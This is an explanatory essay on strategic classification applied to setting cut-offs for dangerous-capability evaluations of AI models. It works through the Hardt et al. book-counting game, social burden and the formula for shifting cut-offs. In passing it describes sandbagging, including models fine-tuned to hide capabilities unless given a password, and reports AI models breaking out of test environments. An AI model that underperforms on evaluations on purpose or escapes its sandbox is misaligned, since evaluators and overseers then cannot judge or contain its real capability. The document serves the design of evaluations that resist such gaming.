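# Strategic classification and pass/fail cut-offs for dangerous-capability evaluations

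## What capability thresholds and strategic classification are

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules announced in advance to people who can change their observed features by spending money or effort. For example, when a bank publishes its lending criteria or a school publishes its admission criteria, some applicants will take steps to meet them. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies use these tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, and lawmakers have begun to require them to explain how. The two subjects developed separately, but strategic classification is relevant to these evaluations because a developer that knows the test can train its model to get the result it wants.

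### From tasks to a cut-off

Evaluators cannot test a dangerous capability by letting someone use a model to cause harm, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Staff identify which capabilities would let someone cause severe harm, assemble a suite of proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to score highly. They also decide which score on the suite corresponds to the point at which misuse becomes possible. If the model scores below that, the company can argue that the model lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards.

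The danger level is the true capability at which a model needs stricter safeguards, whatever its test score. The cut-off is the test score at or above which the evaluator treats the model as dangerous. A model passes if it scores below the cut-off, though some evaluators say a model "passes" a task when it solves it. Test scores measure capability only roughly, so a dangerous model can score below the cut-off (a false pass), and a safe model can score at or above it (a false alarm).

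Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. A model reaches one of its danger levels if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic plans filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. This danger level is defined in words and can't be measured directly, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached it.

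Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives examples of the proxies. Google's testers gave the model open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions, including a set on troubleshooting complex virology experiments. They also had experts play through attack scenarios and compare the model's help with what is already on the web. Google treats the knowledge tested by the multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore stronger evidence against danger than a high score is for it, but only if the low score reflects the model's actual ability.

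Even a score nobody has gamed can be a poor measure of potential harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares two human trials. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed the multistage work. Protocols are easy to score, but someone who has written a good one may still be unable to carry it out.

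This gap is smaller in cybersecurity, since the attack itself happens on a computer. Evaluators often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on one such exercise rose from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for a successor in November.

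Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development.

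*Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score may only mean that the answers had leaked into the training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this version and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by security experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained it to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring, and initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

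No single number decided that case. A strict cut-off, meaning one score with a consequence attached, is a simplification of what companies do, though Google comes somewhat closer to it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) pairs its critical capability levels, which are danger levels in the sense used here, with "alert thresholds" that should be met before a model can reach the critical level unnoticed between two full assessments. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older cyber set and met the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 newer challenges from end to end, and Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. The gap between the alert threshold and the danger level allows for progress between assessments, which is a different concern from a developer training a model to score lower.

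Such thresholds are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit evaluator, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all members of this industry body have frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces these rules, and New York's RAISE Act, back to the companies' own frameworks. In the passages METR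 quotes from the Code and the California law, developers write the actual thresholds themselves.

### Why a developer would want a low score

A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation brings obligations, so a developer has an incentive for its model to score low. On an ordinary leaderboard, developers want high scores, and familiar kinds of cheating, such as training on the test questions, raise them.

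*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that stricter security for the company's research caused great cost and delay. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Monitoring took up roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. Part of this stems from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools specifically because the model might be Critical. A developer's passing gain is the money and time to market it saves when its model stays under the cut-off.

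None of this is evidence that OpenAI gamed anything. It published the high scores and accepted the delay. Companies also want their models to be good at cybersecurity, because customers who defend networks will pay for it. The temptation is therefore to sell a model that does everything customers want but still scores low on one particular test.

Fine-tuning is the obvious way to make a model give wrong answers about a subject such as virology. A developer first trains a large model on an enormous body of general data, then continues training it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. Companies use the same procedure to teach models to follow instructions, write better code or refuse harmful requests.

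Evaluators, by contrast, try to bring out a model's full capability through prompting, tools or fine-tuning, which they call elicitation. Google's evaluators, for instance, give a model extra computing time and "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI measured Astra's cyber skill with the access it gives to vetted defenders, because the default version would have shown less of that skill. METR found a commitment to elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies it surveyed. Without elicitation, a score is only a lower bound on capability, because someone who tried harder might get more from the model. Google acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. Researchers have also tested how much of a hidden capability an evaluator can recover by fine-tuning the model.

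Strategic underperformance on an evaluation is called sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) defined the term to include underperformance caused by the developer as well as underperformance that originates with the model. The paper showed that simple instructions could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of the time, do worse on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their results on harmless ones. It also showed that models could be fine-tuned to hide specific capabilities unless the user supplied a password. These models also hid the capabilities on questions outside the fine-tuning data, including those in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The experiments showed that a developer could do this with 2024 technology, but did not show whether any developer has. Leading companies now look for sandbagging, and both OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for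 GPT-6 Astra and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover it.

In the password experiment, the model would look safe to an evaluator without the password because it would score low, even though it had the capability.

### The school that counts books

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' home, so a school might ask applicants how many books their family owns. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the question can buy books that nobody will read. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once people aim at it.

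"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury, the school, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant, who represents the families, knows the rule and can change what the school sees, at a cost both players know. A family's payoff is the value of being accepted minus what it spends to get accepted. The school wants to classify as many households correctly as possible, based on what each was like before the family bought anything to influence the decision.

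Suppose a place at the school is worth $500 to every family, a book costs $5, and the school requires each family to own 200 books. A family that owns 150 can buy the other 50 for $250, so it does. A family that owns 90 would have to spend $550 to get a place worth $500, so it buys none. Each family has made its best response, the choice that leaves it best off given the rule.

The school has committed to its rule and cannot change it after the families have acted. If parents suspected that the school would notice all the unread books on admission day and quietly raise the requirement from 200 to 300, the announced figure would tell them very little, and they could not work out how many books to buy. Google's framework leaves some room for this kind of change, since the company may update an alert threshold after a model has reached it if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level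 still distant.

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player commits first and the others respond knowing that commitment. Because the school moves first, it can forecast which families will buy books under each rule it might announce, count the mistakes it would then make, and choose the rule with the fewest. In the example, it would see that requiring 200 books admits every family that started with more than 100. This observation leads almost directly to the theorem about raising the bar.

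Hardt and colleagues point out that a good student's admission to a good college benefits both the school and the family, which is why their model does not assume, as earlier ones did, that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Similarly, a developer with a safe model and an evaluator both want that model to pass.

The theory also has some evidence from outside the school example. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and estimated how much revenue each change to a review would cost the spammer. They assumed that their estimates were only roughly right and that spammers might game more or less than the theory predicted. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming. This is encouraging for AI, where nobody knows exactly how hard gaming is either, though a spam review is far simpler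 than a language model. One of their examples differs from the school case, because the change that gets a review past the filter can also make it less harmful. A spammer who deletes a link to malicious software may avoid detection, but the review no longer serves its purpose.

In the AI version of this game, whoever sets the cut-off takes the school's place, the developer takes the family's, and the test score replaces the number of books. Families try to raise their number and a developer would try to lower its score, but the comparison of gain with cost works the same way. Buying a hundred books that nobody reads doesn't change the child, so the school can still ask what the household was like before the purchase. Fine-tuning, however, changes the model itself, and people will use the changed model. Its dangerous capability may still be there, locked behind something like a password, or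 it may be gone for good. This raises the question of whether the rule that handles families buying books can also handle developers training models.

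## Why raising the bar answers costly gaming

In the earlier example, a school that asked for 200 books admitted every family that had started with more than 100. If 100 was the number it cared about, its rule made no mistakes, even though some of the shelves it inspected were full of unread books. The school only had to know how many books families would add to get in, and raise its requirement by that number. The central theorem of strategic classification generalises this approach. For a broad class of gaming costs, no rule, however complex, beats a single cut-off raised by exactly the most gaming that would be worth doing to be accepted.

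### The game in symbols

Hardt and colleagues write x for a household as it originally was and h(x) for the truth about it: +1 if the child deserves a place, −1 if not. Jury publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible household. Contestant then turns x into some y at a cost c(x, y), and Jury applies the rule to y. Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

and Jury's payoff is the probability, for a household drawn at random, that f(y) equals h(x), the truth about the original household.

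A rejected family that does nothing gets −1. A family that spends c and gets in receives 1 − c. Spending is better when 1 − c is greater than −1, which means when c is below 2. The 2 is just the distance from −1 to +1, so it fixes the unit in which we measure costs: if a place is worth $500, one unit is $250. At a cost of exactly 2 a family gains nothing by moving, and Hardt and colleagues assume it stays put. (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, let it move. Nothing important depends on this.)

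### Why one cut-off is enough

The theorem needs an assumption about costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

A family that moves from x to y pays c₂(y) − c₁(x), or nothing if that difference is negative. The first term depends only on where the family ends up, and the second only on where it started. For books, both functions are the value of the books on the shelves, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going from 100 to 50 is free. A technical condition requires every value c₁ takes to be a value c₂ takes too, which guarantees that each family has some free option and can decline to game.

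Now take any rule f, however strange, and work out whom it admits once families have responded.

1. A family that starts at x gets in if f accepts some y that the family can reach for less than 2. Otherwise it stays out.
2. Reaching y costs less than 2 exactly when c₂(y) − c₁(x) < 2. (The zero in the formula makes no difference, because zero is below 2 anyway.) Rearranged, this is c₁(x) > c₂(y) − 2.
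3. The family will aim for the cheapest y that f accepts. Let s be the lowest value of c₂ among all the accepted y. Then the family gets in exactly when c₁(x) > s − 2.
4. Nothing about f matters any more except s. So replace f with the plain rule "accept y if c₂(y) is at least s". Its cheapest accepted household also has the value s, so it admits exactly the same families, and Jury's score stays the same.

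Jury therefore loses nothing by considering only cut-offs on c₂. A cut-off at s admits exactly the families with c₁(x) above s − 2, so to admit those with c₁(x) above t, Jury sets s = t + 2.

Suppose a school adopts a strange rule and accepts only homes with exactly 150 books or exactly 400. A family with 300 can give half of them away for free, and a family with 140 can buy ten. No family needs to aim for 400, so the school ends up with the same pupils as if it had asked for at least 150.

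When there are several features, the theorem also determines what to measure. Suppose each feature costs a fixed amount per unit to increase. Then c₂ is the sum of the features, each weighted by its cost, so features that are easy to fake get little weight, however well they predicted merit before anyone gamed them. Even the best cut-off on that sum may be poor if the features that are hard to fake have little to do with merit.

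### The school's new bar

Suppose a place is still worth $500 but books now cost $10 each, or 0.04 in Jury's units. Fifty books would cost 2, the full value of a place, so a family will buy at most 49. A school that wants the homes with more than 100 books should therefore ask for 150. A family with 101 can buy 49 more for 1.96 and get in, but a family with 100 would need 50 and gain nothing by buying them, so it stays out.

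The cheaper the books, the higher the bar has to be. At $1 each, the school must require 600 books. Raising the bar works only against costly gaming. If books are free, every family can reach any number the school accepts, so the school admits either everybody or nobody.

The school also has to know what books cost. If it sets the bar at 150 assuming books cost $10, but families have found a second-hand shop that sells them for $5, it will admit every home that had more than 50 books. If only some families know about the shop, no single bar is right for everyone. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) point out in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* that the original model relies on costs that are the same for everyone and known to Jury.

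### Finding the bar from examples

So far Jury has known everything about the population. In a second version of the game, it has only the cost function and a sample of households as they were before any gaming, each labelled with the right answer. For each household in the sample, Hardt and colleagues' algorithm tries a cut-off about 2 units above that household's starting position. It counts how many sampled households each cut-off would misjudge after gaming, and picks the one with the fewest errors.

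With enough examples, this comes as close as Jury likes to the best possible score. The guarantee is very cautious. By the paper's formula, Jury needs about 400,000 examples to be 95% sure of landing within ten percentage points of the best score. The guarantee holds for any truth h, even one that no efficient algorithm could learn, because gaming blurs the fine detail and Jury has only one number to choose.

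The weak point is the need for a sample of households from before any gaming. A school might survey families before it announces its rule, but afterwards it sees only what families choose to show on their shelves. Dong and colleagues studied a learner in this position, who publishes a rule, sees the manipulated response, learns the right answer and tries again. For a broad family of gaming costs, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule, even after accounting for how people would have responded to that rule.

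Starting without clean data can lead to many mistakes, though. A textbook method called halving follows the majority vote of a list of candidate rules, so each mistake normally eliminates at least half the list. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) showed that halving can be wrong in every round when applicants are strategic. They also proved that no method without randomness can guarantee fewer mistakes than roughly the number of alternative profiles within an applicant's reach. Shen and colleagues did better under the stronger assumption of a clear gap between deserving and undeserving applicants. Their algorithms limit both the number of mistakes and the number of times applicants manipulate.

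Separable costs also matter for computation. Suppose costs behave like distances, so that going from x to y costs as much as going back, and a detour never saves money. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard for such costs in general, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even if Jury knows the right answer for every household.

In the paper's construction, imitating another household costs either 1.5, which is worthwhile, or 2.5, which isn't. Each household will therefore imitate only certain neighbours, and accepting one household lets in every household that would imitate it, deserving or not. This makes choosing which households to accept as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem of deciding whether many logical conditions can all hold at once.

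This result is about the worst case. If people can game in a few different ways, each with a separable cost, and they choose the one with the lowest cost, a version of the algorithm with one cut-off per way still works, although its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways. The problem does not arise with a single number, such as a count of books.

### The spam experiment

The experiment used 7,076 short reviews from the social network Apontador, half of them spam. Of the 60 available features, Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 that best separated spam from the rest, and gave each a rough cost for a spammer to change it. They set a high cost for removing links, phone numbers or email addresses and for gaining followers, and a tenth of that cost for changing the number of words or capital letters.

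They deliberately made these estimates wrong in two ways. The simulated spammers' costs included an extra non-separable term, and the algorithm used weights distorted by random noise. The standard classifier it beat was a linear support vector machine, which ignores gaming.

The experiment used real reviews but simulated the gaming by calculating each spammer's best response with a formula. No actual spammer ever saw the new filter. The win therefore shows that the method tolerates errors in the assumed costs of gaming, but it is no evidence about how spammers behave.

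Hardt and colleagues also blended their classifier with the standard one, and the blend was often more accurate than their method alone. At one end of the range, the blend was just the standard classifier with its cut-off moved. This is encouraging for anyone who has a decent test and wants to avoid designing a new one.

### What deserving applicants pay

The family with 101 books deserved its place from the start. Under the new bar, it spends $490 on books nobody will read to get a place worth $500. That $490 counts toward what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the social burden, which is the average amount a deserving person would have to spend to reach the bar. The average includes deserving people who would choose not to spend the money.

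To see how the burden changes, suppose there are 200 families, each with a different number of books from 1 to 200. Those with more than 100 deserve a place. Books cost $10 each, and every family responds perfectly.

| Books required | Undeserving families admitted | Deserving families rejected | Correct decisions | Average cost for a deserving family to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 49 | 0 | 75.5% | $0 |
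| 125 | 25 | 0 | 87.5% | $30 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 100% | $122.50 |
| 175 | 0 | 25 | 87.5% | $277.50 |

As the bar rises, accuracy climbs to a peak and then falls, while the burden only increases. Milli and colleagues proved that this holds whenever looking more deserving always takes more effort or money and looking less deserving takes none. Any rule that is more accurate than the naive one, which ignores gaming, also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any rule worth considering, because a still higher bar would reduce accuracy and add to the burden. They conclude that an institution should usually choose a bar between the naive one and the most accurate one, depending on how much weight it gives to the burden on deserving people.

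The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues found in 301,536 American credit scores that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the cut-off to stop gaming would therefore burden creditworthy black borrowers more than creditworthy white ones, and the gap would widen as the cut-off rose. The same happens when two groups start out equal but gaming is harder for one of them.

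In some settings the burden is absurd as well as unfair. Dong and colleagues note that the optimal spam filter may reach its accuracy only if legitimate senders also doctor their emails to get past it. They therefore assume that only spammers game. A simulated example in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) gives an idea of the possible size of the trade-off. A rule that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate with a very low burden, and the standard remedy was 88.4% accurate with a very high one. (Leaving applicants unsure of the exact rule, the paper's own proposal, did better than the standard remedy on both.)

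The argument so far assumes that the spending is pure waste. If some of the children read the new books, the best bar lies between the naive one and the gaming-proof one. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves this for a single score.

### Applicants who game badly, or not at all

Every result so far assumes that families respond perfectly, which is still the usual assumption according to *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026). If families buy either exactly enough books to reach the bar or none at all, many should end up right at the bar and none just below it, which is easy to check.

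In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) looked for this pattern in earlier studies and mostly did not find it. American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as a cut-off for their best rates, yet the distribution of scores in a 2003 dataset is smooth around 620. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but ratings don't bunch at the rounding points. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid people if it guessed that they had high incomes. Even participants who could see the exact formula responded erratically, though they tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded.

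If nobody in the population of 200 families games, a bar of 150 turns away the 49 deserving families with between 101 and 149 books. Accuracy is then 75.5%, the same as the naive bar achieves when everybody games. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this error over-defense, and the opposite error, in which people game harder than the designer expected, under-defense.

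Lv and colleagues simulated applicants with three biases familiar from psychology: they feel losses more than gains, judge their chances from a rough personal reference point, and overrate small probabilities. A classifier designed for perfectly rational applicants lost 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy on each of six datasets when used on these biased applicants. A classifier designed to account for the biases did much better, but the test favored it because the simulated applicants had the kinds of bias it was designed for.

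Jagadeesan and colleagues proved a more general result for a single score. They considered every way of behaving in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth, and nobody who is accepted would be rejected if the bar were lower. Of these, perfect rationality leads to the highest recommended bar and so to the heaviest burden on the deserving, which means that a designer who assumes it is planning for the worst case. In their simulations, the best bar fell as more people declined to game and as the others aimed less accurately.

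They also found that a school that resets its bar every year to suit the applicants it has just seen can settle on a bar if every family games, but never settles if even a small share are honest. When some are honest, the school sees deserving families just below the bar and lowers it to let them in. The gamers then take advantage, and the school raises the bar again.

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* that clumsy gaming can hurt the school as well as help it, because deserving people may fall short of a bar they could have reached while undeserving people overshoot it. They asked 100 people to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts of a college application, after showing them exactly how much each part counted. With two equally weighted parts, 21 of 27 participants found the best split.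 With four unequally weighted parts, only 1 of 24 did, and participants in that group gave the most important part about four hours too few on average.

Those participants had one attempt at an unfamiliar problem. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe one case where scores did cluster just above the cut-off, as predicted, in New York's high school exit exams. The teachers who marked the papers knew the cut-off and could change scores directly, and they raised some students' scores to just above it until the state reformed its grading in 2012. A developer that can run a capability test on its own model after every round of fine-tuning is more like the teachers than the students. If such a developer wants a particular score, perfect rationality is a less far-fetched assumption than it is for families or borrowers. But not every developer will want to game the test, and a bar set for those that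 do can still misclassify the others.

Since people often need time to learn how to game a new rule, Milli and colleagues suggest starting at the naive cut-off and moving gradually towards the gaming-proof one. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap tips on exploiting Amazon's book recommendations. A gradual approach spares deserving applicants some of the burden in the early years, but it relies on the institution noticing how quickly people get better at gaming the rule.

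## Setting a capability cut-off by the same rule

A school that wants to select homes with more than 100 books sets its cut-off at 150 because it expects families to game the test. AI developers want low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, so an evaluator that expects gaming should lower its cut-off. If models become dangerous at a score of 60, and developers will train a model to score up to 15 points lower in order to pass, the evaluator should announce a cut-off of 45. Whether an evaluator should follow this rule depends on six premises, some of which fit AI models less well than households.

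### Six premises

1. The rule is public and binding. The evaluator announces the test and the cut-off in advance and changes neither after seeing the results.
2. The developer responds optimally. It knows its model's original score, and it trains the model to score lower whenever that pays, and no further than it needs to.
3. The evaluator knows what it costs a developer to lower a score.
4. Danger depends on the original model. A model that was dangerous before the developer trained it to pass is still dangerous afterwards.
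5. The evaluator only measures. It scores the model it receives and does no training of its own.
6. Effort is the only cost of gaming. The developer risks no fine, and the training doesn't spoil anything customers pay for.

The first four premises come from the game as Hardt and colleagues define it. The other two are implicit, since Jury can only accept or reject what it sees, and Contestant's payoff depends only on the result and the cost of getting it. The following sections test these premises.

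If developers are honest, or afraid of fines, they will game the evaluation less than the evaluator expects, and the cut-off will be stricter than it needs to be. If the evaluator overestimates how hard it is for developers to lower a score, dangerous models will pass, which is a worse failure.

### The formula

Let x be a model's original score, s the cut-off, and D the danger level. For now, we assume the test measures an untouched model's capability exactly, so D is a score on the same scale. Lowering the score by one point costs k million dollars, and the gain from passing is G million dollars.

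1. A model that starts below s passes without any help.
2. A model that starts at s or above has to come down by x − s points, which costs k(x − s). (Strictly, it has to land just below s, so the cost is a hair more.)
3. The developer pays for this if k(x − s) is less than G. Rearranged, that is x < s + G/k.
4. A cut-off at s therefore passes every model whose original score is below s + G/k. The distance G/k is the shift.
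5. The evaluator wants to pass exactly the models that start below D, so it sets s + G/k equal to D, which gives

s = D − G/k.

This is Hardt and colleagues' rule with the direction reversed and G in place of their 2. Their theorem also applies, because the cost of moving from x down to y is separable. It equals −ky, which depends only on where the model ends up, minus −kx, which depends only on where it started. As long as k is the same for everyone, no other pass/fail rule based on the score can do better than a single cut-off.

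If the danger level is 60, passing is worth $30 million and each point of reduction costs $2 million, the shift is 15 points and the cut-off is 45. A dangerous model that starts at 60 would have to lose 15 points to pass. That would cost $30 million, as much as passing is worth, so its developer leaves it alone and it fails. A model that starts at 59 is safe, and its developer will spend $28 million to remove the 14 points needed to pass.

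The developer of a safe model that scores 50 must spend $10 million to lower its score by 5 points and get the pass it should have had from the start. This cost is the social burden again, and it falls on the developer of every safe model between 45 and 60. If those models are spread evenly over the range, their developers spend $15 million each on average, half of what passing is worth. The result is odd as policy, since the evaluator classifies these models correctly only because their developers have trained them to do badly on its test.

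Using the wrong value for k does the same harm as using the wrong price for books. If lowering a score by a point actually costs $1.5 million, a cut-off of 45 passes every model whose score started below 65.

### When lowering a score is cheap

At $0.5 million per point, the shift is 60 points and the formula puts the cut-off at 0. No model can score below 0, so none can pass, and every developer has to apply the strict safeguards even if its model is harmless. If the evaluator raised the cut-off to 1, every model that started below 61 would pass. But a safe model that started at 55 would have to get nearly every question wrong to pass.

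Below $0.5 million per point, even that option is unavailable. At $0.4 million the shift is 75 points, so any cut-off above 0 passes models that started at 75. The evaluator has to choose between failing every model and passing some that are well past the danger level.

Multiple-choice tests limit the method further. A model that knows nothing about virology will get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, and to score much lower it has to know the answers and avoid them. To avoid failing ignorant models, an evaluator has to set the cut-off no lower than about 25%. With the danger level at 60%, the cut-off can be shifted down by at most 35 points, so the method needs a cost of at least $0.86 million per point.

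Only the ratio of G to k matters here, which gives a regulator a second lever. If safeguards became cheap enough to cut the passing gain from $30 million to $10 million, the shift at $0.5 million per point would be 20 points and the cut-off would be 40. Making safeguards cheaper helps the test as much as making gaming more expensive does. (All of this takes for granted that each further point costs as much as the last, which is doubtful for fine-tuning.)

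### When some developers game more cheaply than others

Suppose a second developer is less skilled at this kind of training and pays $10 million per point. Its shift is only 3 points, so the right cut-off for its models is 57. The table shows the effect of applying one cut-off to both developers.

| Cut-off | $2 million developer passes models below | $10 million developer passes models below | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
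|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | 48 | none | the second developer's, from 48 to 60 |
| 51 | 66 | 54 | the first developer's, from 60 to 66 | the second developer's, from 54 to 60 |
| 57 | 72 | 60 | the first developer's, from 60 to 72 | none |

No cut-off between 45 and 57 avoids both errors, and any cut-off outside that range is worse. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves this for two groups of applicants, one of which can game the test more easily. Any cut-off outside the range between the two groups' ideal cut-offs is worse than the nearer ideal. Within that range, raising the cut-off reduces wrongful acceptances in the group that games more easily but increases wrongful rejections in the other.

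The evaluator could avoid this problem by giving each developer its own cut-off. This is feasible because the companies that train frontier models are few and known, whereas a school can't tell which families know about the second-hand bookshop. But the evaluator would need to know each company's costs, and each company would have a reason to exaggerate them, because a company with higher costs would get a more lenient cut-off. The scheme would also set the strictest cut-offs for companies that are good at removing dangerous knowledge from models, a skill most people want companies to have.

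In economics, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study the general problem in *Muddled Information*. They describe people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push that action up. An observer sees only the final action, and a high one may come from either source. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

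For a capability test, the natural action is the model's original score, and the sign changes because developers try to lower that score. A model that scores just under 45 could have originally scored anywhere from 45 to 60 if the first developer trained it, but only from 45 to 48 if the second did. In later slides, Frankel and Kartik count skill, private gain and willingness to cheat as parts of gaming ability. All three vary among AI companies. One company may have better fine-tuning methods, and another may have more customers waiting for the model. A third may refuse to game at all, and a cut-off of 45 would then fail all its safe models that score 45 or higher.

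If the gain from passing in the example doubles to $60 million, the two shifts become 30 and 6 points and the ideal cut-offs become 30 and 54. The range in which errors are unavoidable doubles from 12 points to 24. A government that makes the safeguards for dangerous models more demanding, and so more expensive, will therefore get less information from the test used to decide which models need them.

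Evidence from Brazil counts against the general claim. Similar students there took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. *Stakes and Signals*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that the score gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if wealthier families paid for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university.

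One plausible explanation is that whatever helps a student prepare for an exam also helps at university, so admissions officers want to know about it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a designer who values gaming ability for its own sake should indeed rely on the data more. It's hard to see how that would help an evaluator, because if premise 4 holds, a company's talent for lowering virology scores is no evidence of whether its model was dangerous to begin with.

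Frankel and Kartik propose relying less on the score. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020) considers a designer who gives each person an amount that is a linear function of their score, and wants it to match the person's natural action. A steep slope encourages gaming, but a flat line ignores the information in the score. The best slope is always positive, but it is flatter than the one the designer would settle on by repeatedly adjusting to the latest data.

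Suppose gaming ability varies as much as natural scores do, independently of them, and one unit of ability adds one unit to the score when the designer takes scores at face value. Under the paper's formulas, taking scores at face value is then exactly as inaccurate as ignoring them. Repeated adjustment settles on a slope of about 0.68, which cuts this error by about 68%. The best slope, about 0.59, cuts it by 71%. This improvement over repeated adjustment is small, but the paper shows that it can be very large in other cases.

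A pass/fail cut-off is the steepest possible rule, since a single point can be worth $30 million. Suppose instead that the required safeguards increase gradually with the score. A model that scores 45 needs none, each further point adds safeguards costing $2 million, and a model that scores 60 or above needs the full $30 million of safeguards. The first developer now saves $2 million for each point it takes off the score but spends $2 million to do so, so it has no reason to lower the score. The second developer has even less reason.

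Under this schedule, the developer of the model at 50 still pays $10 million, but the money goes to safeguards and the evaluator sees the real score. The second developer also pays $10 million for its model at 50, instead of the full $30 million it would have paid for failing a cut-off of 45. Every model at 60 or above gets the full safeguards. The scheme still needs premise 3, because the slope must not exceed the lowest cost per point among developers, and it only works if partial safeguards are worth having.

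Some current practice favors graded results over a single cut-off, though for other reasons. Shah and colleagues write that evaluations should ideally capture gradual improvement, for instance through milestones within a task, instead of a binary pass or fail. The 2026 version of Google's framework added "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones and bring proportionate mitigations, to catch significant risks that appear earlier. Two modest steps also reward gaming less than one large step does, because the gain from passing each is smaller.

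### When a false pass is worse than a false alarm

A false alarm costs a company money and delays a useful product, whereas a false pass could contribute to an epidemic. The cut-offs so far give both errors equal weight, as Hardt and colleagues do.

Suppose the two developers release the same number of models, spread evenly over the scores around the danger level. Each point the evaluator adds to the cut-off, from 45 up to 57, creates as many false passes as it removes false alarms. If the two errors are equally bad, every cut-off in that range does the same total harm. If a false pass is even slightly worse, the best cut-off is 45.

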